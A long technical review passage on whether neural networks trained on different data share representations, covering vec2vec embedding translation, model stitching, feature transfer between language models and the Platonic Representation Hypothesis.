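Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. They used vectors of a million passages from each encoder, with no passage shared between the two sets. To test it, they translated vectors of new passages and searched for the right match among 8,192 candidates. With five encoders (gtr, e5, gte, stella and granite), top-1 accuracy was between 82 and 100% in all 20 translation directions.

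In six of those directions, the vectors match with 99 to 100% accuracy even without translation, so vec2vec's results there are less impressive than they look. These directions are between the encoders e5, gte and stella, which all build on BERT, an older language model, and have presumably kept much of the orientation of its coordinates. For every other pair, accuracy without translation is about zero, so vec2vec does find a map between the encoders.

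The five encoders also had different training data, and translation between them still worked, so some differences in training data are harmless. Jha and colleagues didn't measure how much the datasets overlap, so we can't tell how large those differences are.

### Unstable training and a simpler method

As with word embeddings, the search often fails even though the two spaces match well. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec from 15 random seeds on each of two encoder pairs, one related and one unrelated, with a fixed limit on training time. For the related pair, 14 runs reached 80% accuracy and the remaining run reached 72%. For the unrelated pair, only 3 of the 15 runs reached 80%. The paper's main results come from the best of several runs.

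This probably explains why vec2vec looks so much worse in a later test. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) ran it on ten encoder pairs, using the same collection of questions, and reported an average score of 0.41, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score is the share of candidates that lie closer to the translated vector than the right one does.

The instability also makes one of Jha and colleagues' own experiments hard to interpret. When they removed the cycle loss, the geometry loss or the classifiers in the latent space, the accuracy of translation from gte to gtr fell from 91% to zero. They conclude that each part is critical. But gte and gtr are unrelated encoders, so most runs may fail anyway, and confirming the conclusion would require many runs of each variant.

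The amount of text also matters. With a million gtr vectors, accuracy was 1% when there were only 10,000 gte vectors and 81% when there were 50,000. Even at 10,000 the translator had learned something, since the right match ranked about 1,460th on average, compared with the 4,096th expected by chance.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the adversarial training with simpler steps. The program subtracts the average vector from each cloud and sorts each cloud into 20 clusters. It then looks for the pairing of clusters across the two clouds that makes the similarities among clusters agree best. A single attempt is unreliable, so the program repeats this 30 times. It describes each text by its similarities to all the cluster centres, which makes texts from the two encoders comparable. It then pairs each text in one space with the average of its 50 closest texts in the other, and uses the Procrustes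 formula to turn these rough pairs into a map. Finally, it refines the map, much as MUSE and VecMap do.

Mini-vec2vec takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec. It needs only about 26,000 texts per encoder. Accuracy was between 96 and 100% in all 20 directions and barely varied over three runs. In the test by Schnaus and colleagues, mini-vec2vec scored 0.0003.

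Some runs between gtr and gte still end with a worse map, but Dar reports that even these reach about 90% accuracy. The final map is linear and close to a rotation, so on Wikipedia-style text these encoders share concepts in nearly the strictest sense. The vec2vec runs that failed did so because the search didn't find a good map, even though one existed.

### Tweets and hospital records

Jha and colleagues also tested the translators on text unlike anything in their training. On tweets, accuracy stayed at 80% or more in all but one direction, though the task was easier because there were only 800 candidates. On 8,192 hospital records, accuracy often fell steeply. The table compares some results on familiar text with those on the records. The last column shows accuracy on the records when the vectors are compared without translation.

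| Translation | Familiar text, cosine | Familiar text, top-1 | Records, cosine | Records, top-1 | Records, top-1 untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite to gte | 0.87 | 95% | 0.85 | 8% | 0% |
| granite to gtr | 0.80 | 99% | 0.74 | 60% | 0% |
| gtr to e5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.82 | 1% | 0% |
| e5 to gte | 0.90 | 100% | 0.87 | 60% | 98% |
| stella to gte | 0.92 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 100% |

The experiment in the first row measures how well a map learned on one kind of text works on another. The encoders and their training data are the same in both tests, and only the texts differ, so the result does not show an abrupt loss of shared meaning as training data diverge.

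The fall is also a matter of degree. Among the 14 directions between unrelated encoders, accuracy on the records ranges from 1% to 60%. For granite to gte, the right record ranks 346th of 8,192 on average, in the top 5%. A map that becomes less accurate would produce this pattern, whereas a failed search would leave the right record near the middle of the list.

The nearly constant cosine is misleading. For comparison, Jha and colleagues used optimal transport, a standard matching method, to pair the granite vectors with the gte vectors of the same records. It did little better than chance, with an average rank of 3,808. Yet its output, a weighted average of gte vectors, had a cosine of 0.92 with the correct vectors, higher than vec2vec's 0.85.

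This can happen because all the vectors from one encoder point in broadly the same direction. If vectors of length 1 have an average cosine of c with their average direction, two of them have an average cosine of about c² with each other. So if the matching method returned roughly the average of all the records, two unrelated records in gte's space would have a cosine of about 0.92² = 0.85. By that estimate, vec2vec's translation is on average no closer to the right record than a randomly chosen record is. The small part of the vector that differs from the average identifies the right record.

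Dar's results support this explanation. Because mini-vec2vec subtracts the average vector first, its cosine similarity for translating granite to gte on familiar text is only 0.56, even though its accuracy is 98%.

The hospital records might be harder to match because they lie closer together, since many use the same phrases and describe similar illnesses, which would leave more near-misses. But when Jha and colleagues used the same method to match gtr to gte on both kinds of text, its poor matches had a cosine of 0.85 on familiar text and 0.87 on the records. The records therefore seem only slightly more crowded on average in gte's space, although an average wouldn't reveal small groups of near-duplicates.

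The row for e5 and gte is more informative. Comparing their vectors without translation matches 98% of the records correctly, so the records are distinct enough to tell apart and the two encoders still represent them similarly. Translating the vectors lowers accuracy to 60%. For this pair, the shared structure is still present on hospital records, and vec2vec's map damages it. The same may be true of granite and gte, but their coordinates can't be compared directly. Testing this would require fitting a map on known pairs of hospital-record vectors and scoring it on others, which Jha and colleagues didn't do. Dar tested mini-vec2vec only on familiar text.

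The 100% for stella and gte doesn't show that vec2vec handles medical text well, because that pair needs no translation.

A translated vector can reveal medical information even when it can't identify the record it came from. Jha and colleagues compared each translated vector with the gte vectors of 2,673 disease descriptions and took the ten closest. For translations from granite to gte, at least one of the ten was correct for 36% of records, compared with 13% without translation. The figure was 100% with gte's own vectors and 76% with granite's own. Translation lost much of the medical content but kept enough to breach a patient's privacy.

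### Why errors grow on unfamiliar text

A standard result about linear regression shows how a map can be accurate on one kind of text and poor on another. Suppose one linear map is right for all texts, and someone estimates it by least squares from m known pairs with noise of variance σ². For large m, the average squared error in each coordinate of a translated vector is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{\lambda_j}$$

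Here λⱼ is how much the familiar text varies along direction j, and μⱼ is the same quantity for the new text. On familiar text, every ratio μⱼ/λⱼ is 1. If the vectors have 300 dimensions and the new text varies 100 times as much along ten of them, the sum rises from 300 to 1,290, so the squared error is 4.3 times as large. Wikipedia passages may hardly vary along the directions that separate one heart condition from another, in which case a map fitted to them will be least accurate along those directions.

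Under these assumptions, the error grows smoothly as the text becomes less familiar, but top-1 accuracy can still drop steeply, as it did in the two-cloud model.

In *Generalizable and Composable Multi-Model Embedding Translation*, Yang and Cao derive an error bound for translation between encoders. They use it to explain why errors grow systematically on unfamiliar inputs, when a search mixes vectors from several models, and when translations are chained. To reduce these errors, they use specialised modules that adjust the translation locally. In tests on ten encoders and six datasets, mixing and chaining reduced recall, the share of relevant items found in the top 100 results, by 0.5 to 2.6% with their method and by 7.2 to 92.3% with earlier ones. The losses their method avoided therefore don't come from missing structure in the encoders.

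### Encoders that learned from different material

CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, is the clearest case of different training data in the vec2vec experiments. On familiar text, the accuracy of translation into CLIP's space was 35% from granite, 31% from stella and 13% from gtr, but only 1% from e5 and 0% from gte. In the other direction, accuracy was 72% for granite, 61% for stella and about zero for e5 and gte.

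These scores are well below those between ordinary text encoders, but the zeros probably come from failed searches. Vec2vec translates from CLIP to stella with 61% accuracy and from stella to gte with 100%. Applying the two in sequence should give a usable translation from CLIP to gte, even if errors accumulate, but the direct search found none. CLIP also has a different training objective and fewer dimensions, so its training data may not account for the whole decline in the other pairs.

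Schnaus and colleagues went further and matched image models with language models that had been trained independently. Their method, GeoWarP, pairs clusters as mini-vec2vec does, but with a better solver, and then alternates between matching individual items and refitting a rotation. It was tested on a set of photographs and captions without seeing any known photograph-caption pairs. On average over 21 pairs of models, it placed the right caption closer to the photograph than about 85% of the other captions, which is a score of 0.154 (lower is better). CLIP, which learned from 400 million known image-text pairs, scores 0.0006.

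The match often recovers the type of scene or object but not the exact caption. When the photographs and captions came from different collections, the average worsened to 0.236. The team also used the maps to sort small photographs into ten classes by comparing them with the class names. This put 47% in the right class, compared with 10% by chance. So models that learned from entirely different kinds of data can still share broad categories when finer distinctions no longer match.

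The team also compared pairs of models from seven fields, including medicine, chemistry and astronomy. The higher the CKA between two models, the better GeoWarP aligned them, and CKA accounted for 69% of the variation in the results. This correlation could come from a gradual relationship, or from separate groups of successes at high CKA and failures at low CKA. CKA can't be used in practice to predict poor alignment, because computing it requires the known pairs that the method is meant to do without.

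*Nature vs. Nurture* translates between every pair in a varied collection of image models, using linear adapters and a shared latent space. It finds clear limits to compatibility. How well two models translate into each other follows a pattern like a family tree, which reflects both their architecture and their training. Because architecture and training usually differ together, the pattern doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

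*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares four models that differ only in their training images, and scores each on how universal its representations are. The model trained only on faces scored 0.056, just over half the 0.102 to 0.106 scored by those trained on varied objects. However, all four scores were low compared with the median of 0.22 for the paper's full set of models. The choice of training data made little difference in the paper's other comparisons, including one of seven CLIP models trained on different large collections of captioned images.

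### Molecules and materials

Scientific models can differ more in their training data. Some have learned only from crystals and others only from small molecules, although the same physical laws govern both. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Many were interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them. The main similarity score was a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of items that are close neighbours in both models.

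On materials like those in their training data, the more accurate potentials agreed more closely with the best one, while weak ones differed from it and from each other. Training data also mattered more than architecture. An eSEN model trained on the OMat24 dataset was closer to a model with a different architecture trained on the same data than to an eSEN model trained on other materials.

The MACE family allows a particularly direct comparison because MACE-OFF, trained on small molecules, and MACE-MP, trained on materials, have very similar architectures. MACE-OFF's representations differed from those of nearly all the materials models, including MACE-MP, although it still predicted the energies of small molecules well. The energies in the two training sets were calculated with different methods, which may account for part of the difference in representations.

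On unfamiliar inputs the grouping reversed. Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models large, complex molecules that few of them had trained on, and the representations now grouped by architecture rather than by training data. Most models predicted these molecules poorly, yet by one measure they agreed more than before. This measure, information imbalance, is

$$\Delta(A\to B) \approx \frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle\text{rank in } B \text{ of each item's nearest neighbour in } A\big\rangle$$

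This measure is near 0 if A's nearest neighbours are also close in B and near 1 if the two models are unrelated. On the unfamiliar molecules, it was low in both directions for most pairs of models. The variant of CKA, by contrast, showed less agreement on these molecules than on familiar materials.

The two results are compatible. The comparison used 50,000 structures, and the CKA variant counted each structure's 25 nearest neighbours. If each structure's nearest neighbour in model A ranks 500th in model B, the information imbalance is only 0.02, but that neighbour is far outside the closest 25 in B. The models seem to sort unfamiliar molecules into similar broad groups and to disagree about the details.

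Edamadaka and colleagues interpret the broad agreement as a collapse onto a shared representation that lacks important information. If they are right, a high similarity score on unfamiliar inputs may mean only that both models' representations lack the same information. If models trained on increasingly different data were compared on such inputs, their agreement could rise while useful shared meaning fell.

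Some of these findings are unsettled. The paper's summary says that models trained on different datasets represent small molecules very similarly, but its discussion says that such models often learn information that doesn't overlap. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also points out a conflict with another study. Edamadaka and colleagues found strong agreement between MACE and some models in the Orb-v3 family, whereas Li and Walsh found almost no overlap between the neighbours of MACE and Orb-v3 models. The two teams may have used different criteria, data or layers.

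### Galaxies

In astronomy, specialised training data made less difference. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, gave images of galaxies to eleven families of models, most of which were trained on everyday photographs or on photographs and text. Only one, AstroPTv2, was trained mainly on images of galaxies. They measured how much each galaxy's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between models, and how well a linear function of each model's vectors predicted a galaxy's distance, mass and rate of star formation.

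Models that predicted these properties better also tended to share more galaxy neighbours with other models, with a correlation of about 0.45. Similarity measured by CKA showed no such trend. AstroPTv2, which was trained on galaxies instead of everyday photographs, fitted the same pattern as the general models in both its predictions and its similarity to them. This suggests that training on galaxies did not destroy the similarity between models.

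Borrell and colleagues also removed from the vectors the directions that predict the physical properties. This lowered agreement in all 21 pairs they tested, whereas removing random directions didn't. So the models' agreement partly reflects real facts about galaxies.

This is only indirect evidence about diverging data. AstroPTv2 is a single family with its own architecture and objective, and galaxies are familiar inputs for it but not for the other models. The correlations also leave out DINOv3, a family whose larger models agreed less with the others. An earlier version of *The Platonic Universe*, by Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, had reported that agreement generally rises with model size.

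### A missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of translation between a general text encoder and one trained on medical, legal or programming text. The test on hospital records used medical text, but all its encoders were general ones. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) observes that most studies of universal representations compare models with very similar training data, so they may have missed differences that more varied data would reveal.

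Comparing existing encoders wouldn't settle the question, because many specialised encoders start as general ones and may keep the original coordinates, as the three BERT encoders appear to have done. A better experiment would be to train encoders of one design from random weights on mixtures of general and medical text, raising the medical share in small steps and using several seeds at each step. Every encoder would then process the same general and medical test passages.

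At each step, the researchers would fit one map using known pairs and search for another without using any pairs. They would compare the two to distinguish a loss of shared structure from a failed search. They would also report results for general and medical passages separately, to tell the effect of different training data apart from the effect of unfamiliar text.

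## Joining the layers of two networks

Translation between encoders compares the networks' final vectors. To compare intermediate layers, researchers join parts of two networks, a method called model stitching. The early layers of one network, the sender, process an input, and a small trained connector passes the result to the later layers of the other network, the receiver, which finish the task. If the joined network performs well, the receiver can apparently use what the sender computed.

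### The stitching penalty

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, give the stitching penalty a formal definition. Let r be the sender's early layers, A the receiver, $A_{>\ell}$ its layers after layer ℓ, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed connectors and L the error on the task. Then

$$\text{penalty} = \min_{s\in\mathcal{S}} L(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r) - L(A)$$

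where the circles mean that the output of r goes into s and the output of s goes into the receiver. If the receiver misclassifies 5% of images by itself and 8% after stitching, the penalty is 3 percentage points. A negative penalty means that the sender's layers serve the receiver better than its own do. In practice, researchers freeze both networks, train only the connector and measure the error on new images. If training misses the best connector, the measured penalty will be too high.

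The connector has to be weak, because a powerful one could learn the task itself and make any sender look compatible. Image networks usually store one vector for each position in the image, and the standard connector applies the same affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) to each vector. It can rotate, stretch or drop directions, but it can't move information between positions.

As a check, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high at late layers but low at the earliest ones, so a low penalty at the earliest layers is little evidence of what the sender has learned. They also tried retraining all of the receiver's later layers instead of training a small connector, but that method could fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one.

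### Photographs of objects and places

The first stitching experiment already varied the training data. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, used AlexNet as the receiver. It had learned to classify objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and had an error of 43%. One sender had also trained on ImageNet, another on photographs of places, and a third on a mixture of the two. Lenc and Vedaldi trained the connectors on ImageNet images. The penalties, in percentage points, were:

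| Convolutional layers taken from the sender | Sender trained on ImageNet | Trained on both | Trained on places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 22 |

Without a trained connector, the error was above 99% even though the networks had similar designs.

The first column is the baseline for two networks with the same kind of training data. As the join moves deeper, the sender trained on places loses 0, 1, 4, 8 and 15 more points than this baseline. So the effect of different data grows steadily with depth, and the first two layers are nearly interchangeable.

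The rows show how the penalty depends on the training data, but only at three points. With all five layers from the sender, the penalty rises from 7 to 9 to 22, so most of the increase occurs between the mixed training set and the one with no ImageNet images. That resembles the results from federated learning, where a small share of other classes improved accuracy a lot. But the mixed sender had trained on the receiver's kind of images, and the sender trained on places differed in its labels as well as its images. Each column also comes from a single sender, so the table can't show whether the penalty rises gradually or abruptly.

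### Seeds, samples and labels

Bansal and colleagues applied the method more widely, to pairs of image classifiers trained from different random starts. They used six designs, including residual networks of several sizes and a vision transformer. Wherever they joined a pair, the error on CIFAR-10 rose by at most 3 points.

The result was similar for networks trained on separate sets of images. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, CKA fell steadily as classifiers shared fewer training examples. These findings can both be true if training on different samples changes a layer's geometry without removing the information that later layers use. In both experiments, the two sets of images came from the same distribution.

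The amount of training data mattered more in the middle layers than in the first few. Bansal and colleagues stitched senders trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images into a receiver trained on 10,000. In the first few layers, the three senders did about equally well. In the middle layers, the sender trained on 25,000 images improved the receiver, while the one trained on 5,000 made it worse. Early layers seem to need few examples. When Bansal and colleagues trained the first three and last three layers on 5,000 images, froze them and trained the rest on the full 50,000, accuracy was within about 2 points of the original network's.

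Even a different training method made little difference. Bansal and colleagues stitched three kinds of self-supervised network, which learn from images without labels, into an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Accuracy fell by at most 5 points at any layer.

They also varied the labels in steps, giving random labels to 10, 50 or 100% of the sender's training images. The first half of the sender's layers worked as well as the receiver's own at 10 and 50%, but not at 100%. When half the labels are random, about 55% of the images still have the right label, because a random label is right one time in ten. The sender can therefore still learn the classes, whereas with every label random it can only memorise individual images. The loss occurs between 50 and 100%, but they tested no levels in between, so the experiment doesn't show how abrupt it is.

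### Why CKA can report a distance when stitching doesn't

On CIFAR-10, CKA between a self-supervised network and an ordinary classifier ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, yet the penalty never exceeded 3 points. The main reason is that CKA depends on every direction in which the vectors vary, while the penalty depends only on the directions the receiver uses.

Suppose one network has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance. A second network has the same 100, plus 1,000 more that contain only random noise of the same variance. CKA between them is √(100/1,100), or about 0.30. A connector from the second network to the first can drop the noise, so the penalty is zero.

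CKA is also symmetric, so it can't show that one network's layers are better than another's. It fell as low as 0 between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, even though the layers trained on more images improved the network that received them.

CKA can also be high when the penalty is large. If we shuffle the positions within every image's representation in the same way, CKA stays at 1. But the standard connector can't undo the shuffle, so the receiver gets a scrambled representation and the penalty may be large.

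*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, a score closely related to CKA, to derive an upper bound on the error after stitching. Such a bound can guarantee a small penalty when alignment is high, but the penalty can also be small when alignment is low, as in the example with random coordinates.

### How a connector can succeed without matching

These low penalties suggest that networks share a great deal. But a connector trained on the task only has to make the receiver give the right answer, so it may not reproduce the vectors the receiver normally gets.

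In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined 16 small residual networks in every combination, using connectors to feed every block of one network into every block of another. Accuracy was high whenever the sending layer came at least as late in its network, proportionally, as the receiving layer did in its own. They had expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours. Connectors from untrained networks mostly failed, so the high accuracy wasn't simply due to overly powerful connectors.

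Hernandez and colleagues suggested two explanations. The receiver might need only the image's class, which the sender's late layers supply, or the connector might be "hacking" the receiver with unrealistic vectors that happen to produce the right answer. They compared the connector's output with the receiver's usual vectors, but the results were inconclusive.

Geometry explains why this can happen. Suppose the sender represents each image as a single vector, and these vectors already form ten tight clusters, one per class. Unless the ten cluster centres lie in a space of fewer than nine dimensions, an affine map can send them to any ten points. The connector can therefore move the cat cluster to where the receiver classifies inputs as cats, and the truck cluster to where it classifies them as trucks. This works however the sender separates the classes, and even if the two networks differ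 in which cats they represent as similar.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) demonstrated the problem with extreme cases in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained a sender to recognise plain patches of colour and a receiver to recognise grey handwritten digits, then trained a connector to pair each colour with a digit. The joined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with the receiver's own 99.0% on digits. They also replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to create thousands of examples. The receiver classified these without any loss of accuracy, even though the noise contained no information about digits.

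In another experiment, closer to a realistic difference in training data, Smith and colleagues tested the networks on coloured digits, where each digit always had the same background colour. A sender that had learned to classify by colour stitched perfectly into a receiver that had learned to classify by shape. Hermann and Lampinen found that correlations in the training data can determine whether a network relies on colour or shape, so stitching could completely miss this kind of divergence.

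Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, give direct evidence that connectors produce unusual vectors. For each layer of a receiver, they trained a detector to distinguish the layer's activations on CIFAR-10 images from its activations on unrelated images. Although the joined network was usually very accurate, in most cases the detector could completely separate the connector's output from the receiver's normal activations. The main exceptions were early layers matched with their counterparts in the other network.

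*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* had already reported a similar result from joining a network to itself, using a connector trained to keep accuracy high while lowering CKA between the original and transformed vectors. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed.

A low penalty at a late layer is therefore weak evidence that two networks share meaning, while the results for early layers are more reliable. Balogh and Jelasity still accept poor performance after stitching as evidence that two networks function differently, although a badly trained connector can also cause it. So the 22-point penalty for the network trained on places is more informative than the small penalties between networks trained from different seeds.

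### Matching the vectors directly

One remedy is to change how the connector learns. The method above is called task-loss matching because it trains the connector on the final answers. Direct matching fits the connector to the receiver's own vectors instead:

$$T^* = \arg\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_x \lVert T(f(x)) - g(x)\rVert$$

Here f(x) is the sender's vector for an image x, g(x) is the receiver's, and T is the connector. Fitting T does not use the labels. Researchers can then measure the remaining distance between the vectors, or run the receiver's later layers and measure accuracy.

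Balogh and Jelasity compared the methods using ten residual networks and ten vision transformers. Each layer should match itself best within its own network, and the layer at the same depth in another network of the same design. The table shows how often each method matched layers correctly.

| Method | Same network, residual | Same network, transformer | Two networks, residual | Two networks, transformer |
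|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Direct matching always identified a layer as most similar to itself, but task-loss matching often failed to. No method did well between two transformers, where random guessing would give about 8% accuracy.

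Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether each measure tracks differences in how useful two representations are to a linear classifier. Over twelve tests, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98 for direct matching scored by accuracy, and between 0.63 and 0.99 for CKA.

Direct matching also has a weakness, because it is fitted to reproduce large variations in the receiver's vectors even if they don't affect the later layers, and it may neglect small ones that matter. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, it made accuracy collapse at several layers where task-loss matching worked well. Direct matching can therefore overstate the divergence between two networks, while task-loss matching tends to understate it, so reporting both would at least give readers a range.

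### Testing what the sender ignores

Direct matching can still miss that two networks rely on different features. If every 0 is red and every 1 is green, a sender that uses only colour and a receiver that uses only shape sort the images in the same way. A map fitted to those images may work well on them, but it would fail on a green 0.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address this by changing the images used to train the connector. For each training image, a program starts from random noise and adjusts it until the sender gives it almost the same vector as the original. If the sender responds only to colour, the new version of a red zero may be red but contain no zero. The connector then learns to reproduce the receiver's response to the new image. If the receiver depends on shape, it will respond differently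 to this image than to a real zero, so the connector learns the wrong map. The researchers measure the result on ordinary images.

They joined four senders to the same CIFAR-10 classifier:

- the classifier itself
- a copy trained from another seed
- a self-supervised network
- a network trained on images with an added pixel whose colour revealed the class

With ordinary stitching, all four senders agreed well with the receiver at deep layers, and direct matching gave the same misleading result for the fourth. With the new images, agreement fell more steeply with depth for each successive sender, and soon dropped to chance for the network that relied on the pixel.

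Athanasiadis and colleagues describe these senders as a spectrum of increasing divergence, but the spectrum has no numerical scale. Apart from the usual random alterations, only the fourth sender's training images were different. The ordinary networks with different seeds also differed in which changes they ignored. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause mistakes) differed less.

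None of these stitching studies measures the penalty at many levels of data divergence, so they can't show whether it rises gradually or abruptly. Researchers could extend the pixel experiment to test this. They would vary how often the pixel indicates the right class, from 10% of images, which is chance, to 100%, and train several senders at each level. Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest that the levels should be closest together between 90 and 100%, where their networks switched from shape to colour.

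### Moving features between language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used direct matching to join language models of different sizes through the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They fitted one affine map in each direction and encouraged the two maps to undo each other. The models in each pair came from the same family and were trained on the same data. The table gives the average next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

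| Models | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small joined to large | Large joined to small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues consider these losses close to those of the original models and conclude that the weaker model limits performance. That conclusion fits GPT-2 well when the small model is the sender. But the joined Pythia and Gemma models did worse than either model alone. For Gemma, joining the small model to the large one raised the loss by 0.92, so the typical probability given to the right token fell by about 60%.

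The mapping preserved the vectors better than these losses suggest. When Chen and colleagues mapped the small model's vectors into the large model's space and back, the small model's loss rose by less than 1%. The large model's space can therefore hold nearly everything the small model needs, even if the large model's later layers don't use the mapped vectors well.

A map can also let researchers reuse one model's tools on another, such as probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's vectors. On eight datasets, probes trained on the smaller Pythia model worked about as well on the larger model's mapped vectors as probes trained on the larger model itself. This is an easier test than next-token prediction, because a probe needs only the information relevant to one distinction.

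Results were less even for steering vectors, which are directions along which researchers push a model's activations to change its behaviour. Chen and colleagues found directions that made one Gemma model answer in another European language, then moved them to the other Gemma model. They worked on average, but for most languages transfer was either close to complete or close to absent. Transfer tended to be better for more common languages.

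Individual concepts seem to be lost even though the average is moderate. However, the researchers clipped the transfer score to between 0 and 1, which moves any results outside that range to 0 or 1 and makes the groups look more distinct. Steering towards particular answer formats also transferred less well. Chen and colleagues mention related work by Lee and colleagues and by Oozeer and colleagues, who used linear maps to transfer steering vectors between models of different sizes, including for safety applications.

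Sparse autoencoder features showed a similar split. Chen and colleagues used another language model to rewrite sentences so that their structure stayed the same but their meaning changed. They called a feature structural if it stayed active across the versions and semantic otherwise. One structural feature, for example, responds to the last comma in a list. When they moved features from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the structural ones transferred fairly consistently, while the semantic ones were more likely to transfer either very well or badly.

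To move a whole autoencoder to the large model, one maps that model's vector down, applies the small model's autoencoder and maps the result back up. Autoencoders moved this way worked better than random ones but clearly worse than ones trained on the large model. They were still a useful starting point. With the larger Pythia model, training them further reached high accuracy with 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

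Model size and imperfect maps are likely causes of the uneven transfer. Different training data can't be the cause, because both models in each pair were trained on the same data.

### Moving features to a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning trains a model on new data, starting from the base model's weights. Because the fine-tuned model inherits the base model's coordinates, researchers can try the base model's autoencoder on it without fitting a map between the two models. This often works for chat models, but it failed for an early Gemma model whose weights had changed more than usual during fine-tuning.

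*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* examined a Gemma model fine-tuned on code and a Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics. The more similar the activations were before and after fine-tuning, the better the autoencoders transferred. This fits a gradual loss, but two pairs of models are too few to rule out an abrupt one. A finer test would save a model at many points during fine-tuning, ideally with data from several domains.

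A base model's autoencoder can also miss concepts that fine-tuning adds. Crosscoders avoid this by learning one dictionary of features for both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that earlier work had found concepts with no direction in the base model. But as their title indicates, crosscoders can produce artefacts, so a feature that appears in only one model's half of the dictionary may not be new.

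## Comparisons across many public models

Researchers can also compare how existing public models represent the same inputs. Companies and universities have released hundreds of networks that differ in data, size, architecture and training task. These comparisons include much larger models than the controlled experiments do, but they don't isolate the effect of training data.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

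The best-known claim from such comparisons is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on photographs or on sentences come to represent the same underlying world. Huh and colleagues named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, likening photographs and sentences to the shadows that the prisoners see in place of real things.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why larger models should become more alike. Each additional task or example rules out some representations, leaving fewer that work for all of them. Larger networks can also compute a wider range of functions, so two of them are more likely to reach the same best solution. Finally, networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size.

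If they are right, differences between training sets should matter less as models and datasets grow. They make an exception for special-purpose systems. A model that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane may never have much in common.

They also work through an idealised case, in which a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the inner product of its vectors for observations a and b approaches

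$$f(a)^\top f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + c$$

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. If dogs and leashes occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is about 2.1. It is the same for photographs and for words, provided that each event has exactly one photograph and one description. A vision model and a language model would then have the same pattern of similarities.

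This argument applies to two views of the same events. Medical notes and parliamentary debates describe different events, so the formula gives different similarities for them, however large the models are. For the two models to converge, both datasets would have to grow until they covered the same events. The formula also suggests that the difference would grow smoothly as the datasets diverge. If the ratio for dogs and leashes fell from eight to four in one dataset, the inner product would fall by only 0.7.

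Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a varied set of visual tasks agreed more with each other than weaker ones did. They also gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models, and counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in a vision model and a language model. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models.

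The highest agreement scores were only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also found that CLIP agreed less with language models after further training to classify ImageNet photographs, so narrower training can undo some of the agreement.

### Correcting scores for chance

Unrelated models don't score zero on most measures. If someone shuffles the captions so that each image has a random partner, the expected value of CKA, according to *From Plato to Aristotle*, is

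$$\frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}$$

where n is the number of items and D_A and D_B are the effective numbers of dimensions in which each model's vectors vary. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models with 100 effective dimensions each would score about 0.10, and two with 500 would score 0.49. Larger models usually have longer vectors, so their CKA can rise even if they share nothing more.

Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

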